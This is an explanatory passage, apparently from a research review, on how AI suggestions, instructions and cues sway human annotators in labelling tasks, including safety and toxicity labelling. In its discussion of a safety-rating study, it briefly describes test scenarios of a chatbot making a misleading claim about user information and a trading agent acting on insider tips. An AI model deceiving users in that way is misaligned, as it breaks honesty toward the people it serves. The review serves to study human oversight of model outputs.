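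Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96 (excluding one expert whose work was interrupted). Four people are too few to estimate how strongly suggestions influence experts in general, but expertise did not prevent the effect here.

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked 21 social science students whether tweets supported the government's measures against the virus, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or had nothing to do with them. Seven students saw no suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. For the other seven, the model also learned from each student's own labels during the second of two rounds.

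With the fixed model, the students accepted 73 per cent of suggestions in the first round and 72 per cent in the second. With the updated model, they accepted 68 and then 69 per cent. The fixed model tended to label unrelated tweets as neutral comments on the measures, such as one about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit, and the students corrected 99 of these mistakes. Beck and colleagues read the stable acceptance rates and frequent corrections as signs that the students stayed critical.

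A stable acceptance rate shows that the students' trust didn't grow as they worked, but not how much the suggestions influenced them from the beginning, since they would have chosen some of the accepted labels anyway. Measuring that influence requires blind labels for the same tweets, which exist for 60 expert-labelled tweets that Beck and colleagues used as a quality check.

On those tweets, the fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' labels 97 per cent of the time. Students who saw no suggestions matched the experts 71 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for students who saw the fixed model's suggestions. Because the suggestions were almost identical to the expert labels, they must have moved the students' answers by roughly 20 points, which in this case made the students more accurate.

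The gain in accuracy may not extend to other tweets. The 60 tweets came from the same 200 that Beck and colleagues used to develop the model, and the model was right on only 68 per cent of expert-labelled tweets held out from training. On new tweets, the fixed-model group labelled 41.5 per cent "Comment" and 32.7 per cent "Unrelated", compared with 34.6 and 40.1 per cent in the blind group. This difference is in the direction of the model's most common mistake, and it remained after all the corrections. The evidence is weak because students labelled different new tweets and each group had just seven students.

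| | Schroeder and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Beck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Crowdworkers | Four policy experts | 21 students |
| Choice for each text | Any of 20 labels | Any of 20 topics | One of four labels |
| Source of suggestions | General-purpose models with a list of labels | A general-purpose model with the experts' list of topics | A model trained on the project's expert labels |
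| Match with the model, blind and then assisted | 40%, then 81–87% (majority labels) | Kappa of 0.44, then 0.72 | About 71%, then 91% (check tweets, fixed model) |

These numbers are on different scales, so they don't show which group was most easily influenced. The tasks suggest why the German students might have found it easier to resist the model's suggestions. Each tweet could have only one label, so a student who disagreed with the model had to replace its answer, whereas an annotator with 20 optional labels can accept a plausible suggestion without giving up any of their own. The German model had also learned from the people who wrote the guidelines, while a general-purpose model may apply a label quite differently from anyone on the project.

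### Newer studies with experts and harm labels

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, studied experts who extract details of events from news reports. The experts adopted 60 per cent of the details the model proposed and spent 25 per cent less time on extraction, which fits Choi and colleagues' finding that experts save time. The adoption rate has the same limitation as the German one, because the experts would have picked out some of those details unaided.

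Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, came closer to safety labelling with a dataset of hateful posts that combine text and an image. Their annotators saw a model's label and explanation for the text alone and for the image alone, then labelled the combination. Kappa was 0.59 for the 8,438 posts that passed a quality check, and 0.94 for the 5,569 that remained after the team removed others, mostly for lack of consensus. Because the annotators saw the model's hints, neither figure measures how the hints changed their labels.

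Sun and colleagues' hints could affect the final label even though they did not propose it. In some of the dataset's hardest cases, harmless words and a harmless picture are hateful when combined, so two correct hints of "not hateful" might lead an annotator to the wrong answer. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often annotators recognise such posts with and without the hints.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) included a small comparison of labelling with and without suggestions. Two annotators labelled sentiment and emotion in 40 texts with a model's answers visible, and later worked with the answers hidden. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 per cent longer, so the team went back to showing the answers. However, the annotators had already seen how the model used the labels before its answers were hidden, and may have learned to label as it did.

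### Whether assisted labels are better

Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it, so the comparisons with blind labels do not prove that assisted labels are worse. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model linked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to the label "vegetarian", which human annotators had missed. The annotators saw the model's answers only after making their own first judgement, so the team could use the reminders and still keep the blind labels.

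GPT-4's suggestions may have done the same for the New York quotations. Perhaps 19 speakers did base their decisions on data, and most of the blind annotators overlooked it. In that case, the F1 of 0.79 would be closer to GPT-4's real performance than the F1 of 0.47. But a team with only the assisted labels can't tell whether this happened, because it would also get a high score if the annotators had accepted the model's mistakes.

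Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model and the crowd may interpret labels differently. When they scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the average F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against the blind crowd. The models may have detected things that the crowd missed, or they may have misinterpreted the labels in the same way. The blind crowd's inconsistency would also have lowered both models' scores against it.

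Experts can't always settle disputes over labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on texts where language models mostly agreed, but only 60 per cent of the time on texts where the models disagreed. A single expert's answer is therefore a weak standard for contested items, where annotators most need one.

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from people and models without treating either as the standard. Three trained people and five models independently labelled messages from teachers, using a list of 72 labels. An education researcher then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a preference, the researcher chose the person's labels 51.5 per cent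 of the time, which is so close to half that chance could easily explain the difference.

For some labels, the researcher sided with the models even where the human coders tended to agree with one another. The researcher endorsed the label for English language skills 61 per cent of the time when only a model had applied it, and 30 per cent of the time when only a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders had shared too narrow an interpretation, though another expert might have disagreed.

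None of those people saw the models' labels while they worked, so the result does not show whether suggestions improve human labels. A team could adapt the method by giving an expert two sets of human labels for each item, one made with suggestions and one made without, and hiding the suggestions from the expert. If several experts preferred the sets made with suggestions, that would be good evidence that the suggestions helped.

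Researchers could also test whether suggestions sway annotators without using an expert, by showing half the annotators "Harmful" and the other half "Not harmful" for the same reply, regardless of the model's own answer. If both groups tend to follow the label they see, the suggestions can't be making both sets of labels more accurate. Schroeder et al., Choi et al. and Beck et al. all showed annotators a model's actual answers, so their results don't separate the effect of useful reminders from the influence of seeing any suggestion. Their results also can't give a reliable rate of undercorrection, which requires items where the suggestion is known to be wrong.

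## Suggested answers where there is a right answer

Two annotators who check a model's labels can make the same number of mistakes but leave very different errors in the dataset. One may accept nearly everything, including the model's mistakes, while the other changes labels that were right. Researchers can tell these annotators apart only if they know the correct answers.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

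Undercorrection means accepting a suggested answer that is wrong, and overcorrection means rejecting one that is right. In *Bias in the Loop*, the 2025 study that applied the principles of dependent verification to AI suggestions, Beck and colleagues calculate them as

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

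accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) / all suggestions.

Suppose a model labels 100 replies and gets 90 of them right. An annotator who accepts every label has 90 per cent accuracy, 100 per cent undercorrection and no overcorrection. Another annotator rejects eight of the ten wrong labels but also ten of the 90 right ones, which gives 88 per cent accuracy, 20 per cent undercorrection and 11 per cent overcorrection. The first annotator scores slightly higher on accuracy but catches none of the model's errors. If the ten wrong labels are all dangerous replies that the model marked "Not harmful", a safety team would much rather have the second annotator.

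The formulas also show when checking improves a dataset. Write p for the share of suggestions that are right, U for undercorrection and O for overcorrection. With two possible labels, checking fixes (1 − p)(1 − U) of the labels and spoils pO of them, so accuracy rises only if

(1 − p)(1 − U) > pO.

The second annotator corrected eight wrong labels and changed ten correct ones to wrong. If the model were right 99 per cent of the time and the annotator's rates stayed the same, the annotator would correct fewer than one label in 100 and spoil 11. Questioning the model's labels can therefore help when the model is poor but do harm when it is good.

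Undercorrection alone doesn't measure the suggestion's influence, because an annotator might have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. When there are more than two possible answers, an annotator can also reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong answer.

### Correcting taggers and parsers

Part-of-speech tagging, a basic task in computational linguistics, marks each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. To save time, many projects had a program tag the text first and asked people to correct the tags.

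In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators tag 50 sentences by hand. They later corrected the output of a good tagger (96.4 per cent accurate) on half of the same sentences and of a weak one (81.6 per cent) on the rest.

| Annotator | By hand, then with the good tagger | By hand, then with the weak tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Had tagged text before | 98.4%, then 98.2% | 98.1%, then 95.8% |
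| Had not | 94.1%, then 97.1% | 94.6%, then 95.2% |

The suggestions helped the annotator who was less accurate alone, but the weak ones hurt the other annotator. Fort and Sagot thought the second annotator's new mistakes were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them, and both annotators said they had concentrated more without suggestions. Two people are far too few to settle the matter, but the pattern makes sense, since someone who is right 98 per cent of the time has little to gain from a tagger that is right 82 per cent of the time.

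With the good tagger's suggestions, the two annotators each took about 2.5 minutes to tag ten sentences, compared with about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes by hand. The more experienced annotator's errors were fairly random by hand. With the tagger, they became more systematic and typically repeated its error of tagging past participles as adjectives. Both annotators made that mistake four times in the sentences they corrected from its output. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.98 on those sentences, compared with 0.95 by hand, though mistakes that both annotators copied from the tagger also count as agreement.

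*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured how such copying affects a program's score. The main task was dependency parsing, which means finding the word each word depends on and the grammatical relation between them. Five trained students produced three reference versions of 360 sentences by learners of English. For one version, a student annotated each sentence from scratch and another reviewed it. For the other two, students reviewed the output of two parsing programs, Turbo and RBG. Berzak and colleagues then scored both programs against all three versions by the share of words for which the program got both the dependency and the relation right.

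| Reference version | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers did equally well against the human version, but each beat the other by more than three points when the reference was its own corrected output. A benchmark built from such a reference would favor whichever parser produced the first draft. Each parser also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human version, because the two shared tendencies. Labels that people have corrected from one model's suggestions could similarly inflate a second model's score if it makes similar mistakes.

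The students had to delete a mark on each line to approve the parser's answer, a step Berzak and colleagues had added to prevent passive approval. The human version was also subject to anchoring, since its reviewers started from a draft too, but that draft came from a person rather than from one of the programs under test.

A student who had not worked on the sentence judged which of the disputed answers was better, without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the human answer in 57 to 64 per cent of disputes. The share was 74 to 85 per cent when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 52 to 58 per cent when both parsers had given the same answer. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing annotators only the answers on which several parsers agree, and having them do the rest from scratch.

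### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, so they could choose which would be wrong and in what way, whereas Fort and Sagot, and Berzak and colleagues, had to use whatever errors their programs made. Beck's team asked 2,784 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, to check greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. On a typical screen, participants read that a company's indirect emissions for 2020 were 533 tonnes "according to the AI" and were asked whether this was correct. Experts had already established the right figures, and the rules for choosing them appeared at the bottom of every screen.

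The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, meaning that three features each came in two versions and every combination had its own randomly assigned group:

- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants who marked a suggestion wrong either had to enter the correct figure or did not.
- Participants either could or could not earn a bonus of 75 pence, on top of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10 per cent.

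Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. The results come only from these seven tables.

Three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference to what followed. Beck and colleagues had expected a bad first impression to last. They suggest that participants may have arrived with settled beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Participants who missed the early errors would also have had no reason to become more careful.

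The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or the participants may already have been doing their best.

Requiring the correct figure led participants to make fewer corrections, so they missed more of the wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. Accuracy can stay level because each additional wrong suggestion missed is offset by an additional right one accepted. A labelling form that asks for a written reason only when the annotator overrides the model could discourage corrections in the same way, and a team that tracked only accuracy might not notice.

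People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules. Difficulty with the rules also led people to change correct suggestions. In a table from BlackBerry, accuracy was 21 per cent because recognising that the suggestion was right required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A safety annotator might similarly notice that a model has filed a bomb-making request under "self-harm", but miss that it has misapplied the rule on fictional instructions.

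Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so it isn't clear how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused. Some participants would surely have misread the rules anyway. The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who rejected every suggestion without reading the tables would have been right on four of the seven, or 57 per cent.

The strongest predictor of performance was attitude to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a six-question survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The participants who had not taken the survey, more than half the total, performed much like those with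 more favourable views.

This finding does not justify always hiring sceptics, because most of the suggestions in the seven tables were wrong. A hypothetical sceptic with undercorrection of 25 per cent and overcorrection of 40 per cent would average 69 per cent accuracy on those tables, while an enthusiast with rates of 45 and 25 per cent would average 64. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the sceptic would average 61 per cent and the enthusiast 74. The sceptic would still catch more of the model's mistakes, so the choice depends on whether missing a dangerous reply is worse than mislabelling several harmless ones.

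### Candidate answers and pre-filled steps

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used questions much closer to red-team labelling. Complementarity here means combining people and models so that they correct each other's mistakes. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets. Some ask whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, while others test factual knowledge or reasoning. On Prolific, 416 raters answered the questions, with at least three raters per question in each of three conditions. The raters' most common answer became the committee's answer.

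In one condition, raters had no help. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers with a short rationale for each. Raters saw these in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage them from just accepting its top answer. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller steps, filled in the answers it was confident about, and showed its confidence. Raters could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones.

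| Committee accuracy | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled steps (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5%, then 61.7% with help | 62.5%, then 64.5% with help |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7%, then 20.6% | 36.2%, then 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Detailed robot plans that were unsafe | 89.7%, then 81.2% | 89.7%, then 84.9% |

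The overall averages in the top row barely moved because large gains and losses cancelled out, so a team that looked only at that row would conclude that the candidates made almost no difference. These percentages imply that committees with Sonnet's candidates lost about 220 correct answers on questions Sonnet got wrong and gained about 190 on questions it got right.

The pattern also appeared in individual raters' accuracy, so it did not arise merely from the voting, which can enlarge a small effect. On questions the model got wrong, individual accuracy was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with pre-filled steps, averaged over the eight datasets. On questions the model got right, it was 10.7 and 17.5 points higher, respectively.

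These figures approximate undercorrection and overcorrection, because Shi and colleagues sorted the questions by a separate answer from each model, which did not always match what a rater saw.

The result for unsafe robot plans is worrying because that is where human judgement added the most to the model's. On one large group of robot tasks, unassisted committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, and accepted only two that Sonnet would have refused. With help, committees became better at approving safe plans, but the share of unsafe plans they accepted rose from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent with candidate answers and 15 per cent with pre-filled steps.

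Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that raters were randomly assigned. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted answers about robot tasks, so a few unusually careful raters could account for part of the gap. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so it is impossible to say whether candidate answers or pre-filled steps are inherently safer. Still, the drop on questions the model got wrong appeared with both kinds of help and is what one would expect if raters were deferring to the model.

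Help worked best where the model was much more accurate than the raters. On questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised committee accuracy by more than 30 points. On the held-out test questions of this type, unassisted committees got 38 per cent right and Sonnet got 84.5 per cent, so raters had good reason to defer to the model. On factual questions suited to web searches, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The model that wrote the candidates could not search the web, but some unassisted raters may have.

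Raters offered several candidates were still poor at spotting the right one. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right candidate only 11 per cent of the time, far less often than they would have by choosing at random. The raters could not see the ranking, so the rationales probably revealed which candidate was the favourite.

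In one conversation, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct label was "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Assisted raters saw a rationale for each label. The rationale for "not deceptive" was that the chatbot had truthfully said it lacked the information, while the rationale for "deceptive" began "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters rejected the correct label.

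Raters could also choose the model's answer while doubting it. In another case, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then told its manager about the tips. The correct label was "not deceptive" because the agent had disclosed them. All three unassisted raters chose it, with confidence of 75, 75 and 50 per cent. The three assisted raters all chose "deceptive", the model's top answer, with confidence of only 50, 25 and 50 per cent.

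The model was supposed to pre-fill some steps of each question and leave the uncertain ones to the rater. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 per cent of the steps, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. In one question, raters had to choose the better of two chatbot replies to a user with worries about streaming. The model broke this into steps, such as judging which reply validated the user's concern in more detail, and answered nearly all of them in favour of the same reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters correctly chose the other.

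Suggestions can also increase disagreement. Three raters had to identify a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. The model had answered correctly, but the raters saw only its intermediate steps. Each rater started from a different pre-filled name and date and arrived at a different wrong director. A team that checked for anchoring only by looking for high agreement would have missed this case.

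All these rates depend on the answer key, which can be wrong. Shi and colleagues found a robot task whose official "refuse" label was debatable, and a transcript in which raters who seemed to have over-relied on the model had identified suspicious behaviour not reflected in the key. Fort and Sagot checked one annotator's work by hand and judged it better than their reference. If an annotator rightly rejects a suggestion that matches a mistake in the key, the formulas count the rejection as overcorrection.

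### Evidence, verdicts and critiques

A model can help an annotator without proposing an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared ten kinds of fact-checking help, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Each group of raters saw a different selection of this material, so the experiment could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the verdict.

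The AI gave the right verdict on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, while majority votes by unassisted raters were right on 80.6 per cent. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how consistent its verdicts were. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters 71.3 per cent. They then gave the raters help with those sentences from an assistant less accurate than the raters themselves.

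Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence. Seeing only search results and selected quotations helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When raters with this evidence judged the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the raters had no help. That works out to about 85 per cent accuracy on the uncertain sentences for raters with the evidence.

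The selective-retrieval explanation of anchoring would predict this, because a person who sees only quotations has no answer to defend. However, the model chose the quotations, and a one-sided selection could itself act as a suggestion. Harmfulness may also be harder to settle with evidence than a factual claim. A quotation can prove that a date is wrong, but for the invented bank message an annotator would need something like the written rule and the lines of the reply it applies to.

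As Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, even quoted evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that suggested an answer more strongly made them less accurate. A labelling team that tests an interface on new annotators could therefore choose a form of help that makes them less accurate once they know the task.

Shi and colleagues tested candidate answers, a form of help that falls between evidence and a single verdict. Raters had to choose among the candidates without seeing a ranking or the model's confidence, yet they still followed the model's mistakes. No experiment here compared candidate answers with a single verdict on the same questions, so it is uncertain which makes raters defer more.

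A model can also help raters by writing a critique that points out possible flaws in an output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests showing critiques to human raters, but cautions that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2024 study found that CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code, improved individual people's performance, but that people and the model together did no better than the model alone.

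Critiques may also cause the opposite error. They direct attention to faults, so an annotator who reads one could start to see harm in a harmless reply. Jain and colleagues report that a related kind of help, explanations that argue both for and against an answer, made people less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI but more likely to reject right ones. Testing critiques only on harmful replies would not show whether they cause this error.

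## Instructions, examples and background information

A cue can change a label without suggesting one. For example, an annotator who reads in the instructions that a certain word is harmless in the author's dialect still has to choose the label, but judges the text by a different standard. This effect is harder to evaluate than that of a suggested answer, because the annotator may have needed the information.

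### Telling annotators about a tweet's dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, proposed deliberately priming annotators to reduce racial bias in toxicity labels. They examined two widely used collections of tweets for markers of African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. These markers correlated with crowdworkers' "offensive" labels in one collection at 0.42 and with their "abusive" labels in the other at 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A classifier trained on the first collection labelled 46 per cent of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9 per cent of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95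 per cent, though AAE speakers understand both sentences as harmless.

Sap and colleagues tested whether pointing out a tweet's dialect would change its labels. They chose 1,351 tweets that varied in dialect and toxicity, and collected five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions, using different Mechanical Turk workers for each condition. The control group saw the words "A Twitter user tweeted:" and then the tweet. In the dialect condition, AAE tweets came with the words "which our AI system thinks is in African American English". In the race condition, AAE tweets followed the words "A Twitter user that is likely Black/African American tweeted:".

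The instructions for both primed groups also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, so it was useful to know the dialect or the author's identity before labelling. They gave a reclaimed form of a racial slur and the suffix "-ass" as examples, and called them harmless in AAE or when Black people use them.

Workers then answered whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could be considered offensive to anyone. The results for AAE tweets were:

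| Condition | Workers | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Yes", offensive to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The other answers were "maybe" and "no". With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", both cues lowered the average for "anyone" from 0.55 to 0.44. Only the race cue significantly lowered the average for "you", from 0.33 to 0.25.

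Workers had to guess about other people when judging whether something was "offensive to anyone", so learning how AAE speakers use a word could be enough to change their answer. The dialect cue mainly changed these guesses, as one would expect if it supplied information. The race cue also changed workers' reports of their own reactions ("offensive to you"). Perhaps they took less offence, or perhaps they wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a motive that Sap and colleagues mention as a limitation.

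The effect of the author information is hard to separate from the effects of everything else on the page. In the race condition, the worked examples listed each author's race next to the verdict. Both tweets by Black authors were labeled "not toxic", while most of those by white authors were labeled toxic. The same page warned workers that they might get fewer tasks if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for", which could have produced a demand effect.

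Sap and colleagues also do not report assigning workers to the conditions at random. The 81 workers in the race condition averaged about 83 ratings each, so a few unusually lenient people could have affected the result.

Later papers have cited the method more often than they have tested it. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) cite priming as a way to make annotators more sensitive to dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) uses the result as evidence that part of the racial bias in toxicity detection comes from annotation. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), includes priming but calls it "a tricky task" because it can reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. These citations all refer to the same experiment, so they do not count as replications.

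Other researchers kept the existing labels and tried to correct the model instead. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) did this using an automatic estimate of each tweet's dialect. An obvious reason to prefer this approach is the cost of relabelling. One of the two collections that Sap and colleagues studied has about 100,000 tweets, so five new labels for each would mean half a million judgements.

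### Harmful to whom, and in what way

The choice of question affected workers' answers more than either cue did. Unprimed workers answered "yes" to the "anyone" question 15.6 points more often than to the "you" question, while the race cue lowered the rate of "yes" answers to the "anyone" question by 12.4 points.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from five ethnic groups to rate 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt used to generate it. The prompts came from people trying to get harmful images out of the models. Annotators gave one score from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found the image and another for how harmful they thought other people would find it. On average, 79 per cent of annotators gave higher scores for other people.

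The question also affected how much groups of annotators seemed to disagree. White annotators averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black annotators averaged 1.09 and 1.23. The gap was 0.39 on the first question and 0.19 on the second. The form did not specify who the "others" were, so annotators may have had different people in mind.

The form then asked why the image might be harmful. Annotators could choose violence, sexual content, or stereotypes and hate, or choose "other" and explain. They could also say that they had not understood the image or that it was not harmful. In a separate comment box, many raised issues that no specific option covered. They mentioned fear 233 times, including for images they considered harmless, and objected to distorted bodies and to pictures that didn't match the prompt. One annotator thought a distorted face was "indicative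 of pain", while another dismissed a different distorted face as a harmless rendering fault.

A dataset with only the tick boxes would have lost most of this, or recorded it under whichever category seemed closest. Annotators also seemed to rank the harms, and often mentioned nudity when a stereotype was also present. Wang and colleagues conclude that guidelines influence which images annotators flag. That is plausible, but every annotator had the same instructions and list, so the study could not measure the influence. A direct test would give half the annotators a list that includes "distorted or disturbing image" and compare how often each group reports harm.

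### Examples that people copy

People can pick up patterns from worked examples that the requester never meant to teach. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the datasets' items, which were mostly questions, after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73 per cent of a dataset's examples shared one simple word pattern, and about 61 per cent of the crowdworkers' items followed the same pattern. In one dataset, some 36 per cent of the examples used "What is the name" or very similar wording, as did about 59 per cent of the crowdworkers' questions.

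The task itself could account for some of this repetition, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small trial in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, from instructions with or without examples. On the task about how long events last, 68 per cent of questions followed the "how long" pattern when the instructions had examples, compared with 38 per cent when they had none. Some questions would follow this pattern anyway, because "how long" is the natural way to ask about duration. On the other task, the "What is the name" pattern fell from 32 per cent with examples to 8 per cent without them.

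Copying can also make a model look better than it is. The smaller models that Parmar and colleagues trained on the full datasets averaged 56.4 on test questions with the pattern and 52.4 on those without it. If most test questions follow the pattern, the overall score will hide the weaker performance on the rest.

Writing a question leaves more room for imitation than choosing a label, so these percentages do not apply to annotators who only label. They are more relevant to people who write attacks for red-team datasets from a brief with examples. But annotators who only label could also learn a shortcut from examples. The example "A reply that drafts a fake invoice is Harmful" on the invented screen might lead people to mark any drafted document as harmful. The examples in the race condition could have taught workers that tweets by Black authors are never toxic, which is much cruder than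 the point about dialect.

Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random sample of examples from a large pool. Because the samples are random, a labelling team could also test whether annotators who saw the invoice example marked more drafts as harmful.

### Marked words, prompts and earlier messages

Some cues explain part of the text rather than the task. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, tested such cues at Google with 298 online comments, each judged for toxicity by at least ten annotators. One group saw only the comments. Another saw words for identities, such as religions or sexual orientations, highlighted and labelled with the kind of identity. A third also saw whether each word was neutral or pejorative.

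Chance-corrected agreement was 10 per cent higher than the baseline with the identity labels and 14 per cent higher when the screen also gave the connotations. The typical time for a judgement was 33 seconds at baseline, 60 seconds with the labels alone and 46 seconds with the connotations added. The group shown the connotations may have been faster than the group shown only the labels, despite having more to read, because a "pejorative" tag comes close to a suggested label and so makes the decision easier. Differences between the workers could also explain it.

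Klu and Sethi do not report what share of comments each group called toxic, so the direction of any effect on the labels is unknown. Higher agreement could come from better understanding or from annotators all following the tag. Agreement on toxicity was highest with the connotations, while agreement on whether a comment attacked someone's identity was highest with the identity labels alone. Klu and Sethi took this as a possible sign that each cue was biasing the question it most resembled, and advised caution.

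Accurate background information can also push annotators in opposite directions. A "pejorative" tag on a reclaimed slur would encourage annotators to label a tweet toxic, while a note about the author's dialect would encourage them to label it non-toxic.

Annotators often need the preceding conversation to judge a response. "Yes, double it" is harmless after a question about a soup recipe but could be fatal after one about heart medication. In the study of generated images, the prompt provided this context. One image, from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", looked like a man covered in blood. Annotators gave violence as a reason 28 times and called the image not harmful four times. One remarked that, without the explanation, people would take the stains for blood.

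A harmful prompt can also worsen annotators' ratings of a harmless output. The instructions asked annotators to evaluate the image, but many also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others may have given an image a higher score because of its prompt without saying so. Since nobody rated the images alone, the study can't show how many labels the prompts changed, or in which direction.

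To measure the effect of a conversation, a team could randomly assign annotators to three versions of the same item:

- the reply alone
- the reply with the conversation that led to it
- the same conversation, preceded by a hostile exchange on another subject

A difference between the first two versions would show that context matters, but it could come from useful information, priming or both. The hostile exchange doesn't change what the reply means, so a difference between the last two versions would be much better evidence of priming.

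Random assignment could also test the effect of safety framing. Wang and colleagues thanked annotators in the instructions for helping to make AI assistants "safer for everyone", and included a content warning that the material came from attempts to find safety problems. All the annotators saw both statements, so their effect is unknown. The thanks resemble the vague primes whose effects failed to replicate in psychology. The warning is more likely to matter because it gives annotators reason to expect a lot of harmful material, which they could reasonably take into account when unsure about an image.

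### Whether the cue biases or informs

Sap and colleagues' workers read that certain words were harmless when Black people use them, and then called fewer AAE tweets offensive. One side of the dispute can argue that the workers simply did what the instructions implied, so the new labels record the researchers' opinion instead of an independent judgement. The cue may also lead annotators to give every AAE tweet the benefit of the doubt, and they would then miss real harassment, whose targets may well be Black.

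Supporters of the cue can reply that hiding the dialect doesn't produce a neutral label. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and annotators who don't know how AAE speakers use a word will judge it by the rules of their own dialect. Prejudice may also play a part. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist. But the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, so many mistakes could still come from well-meaning people who don't know the dialect.

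The two sides also want the label for different purposes. A platform that wants to predict which posts strangers will report has some reason to hide the author's dialect from annotators, since strangers may not recognise it either. There is a much stronger reason to show the dialect when a platform is deciding whose posts to delete.

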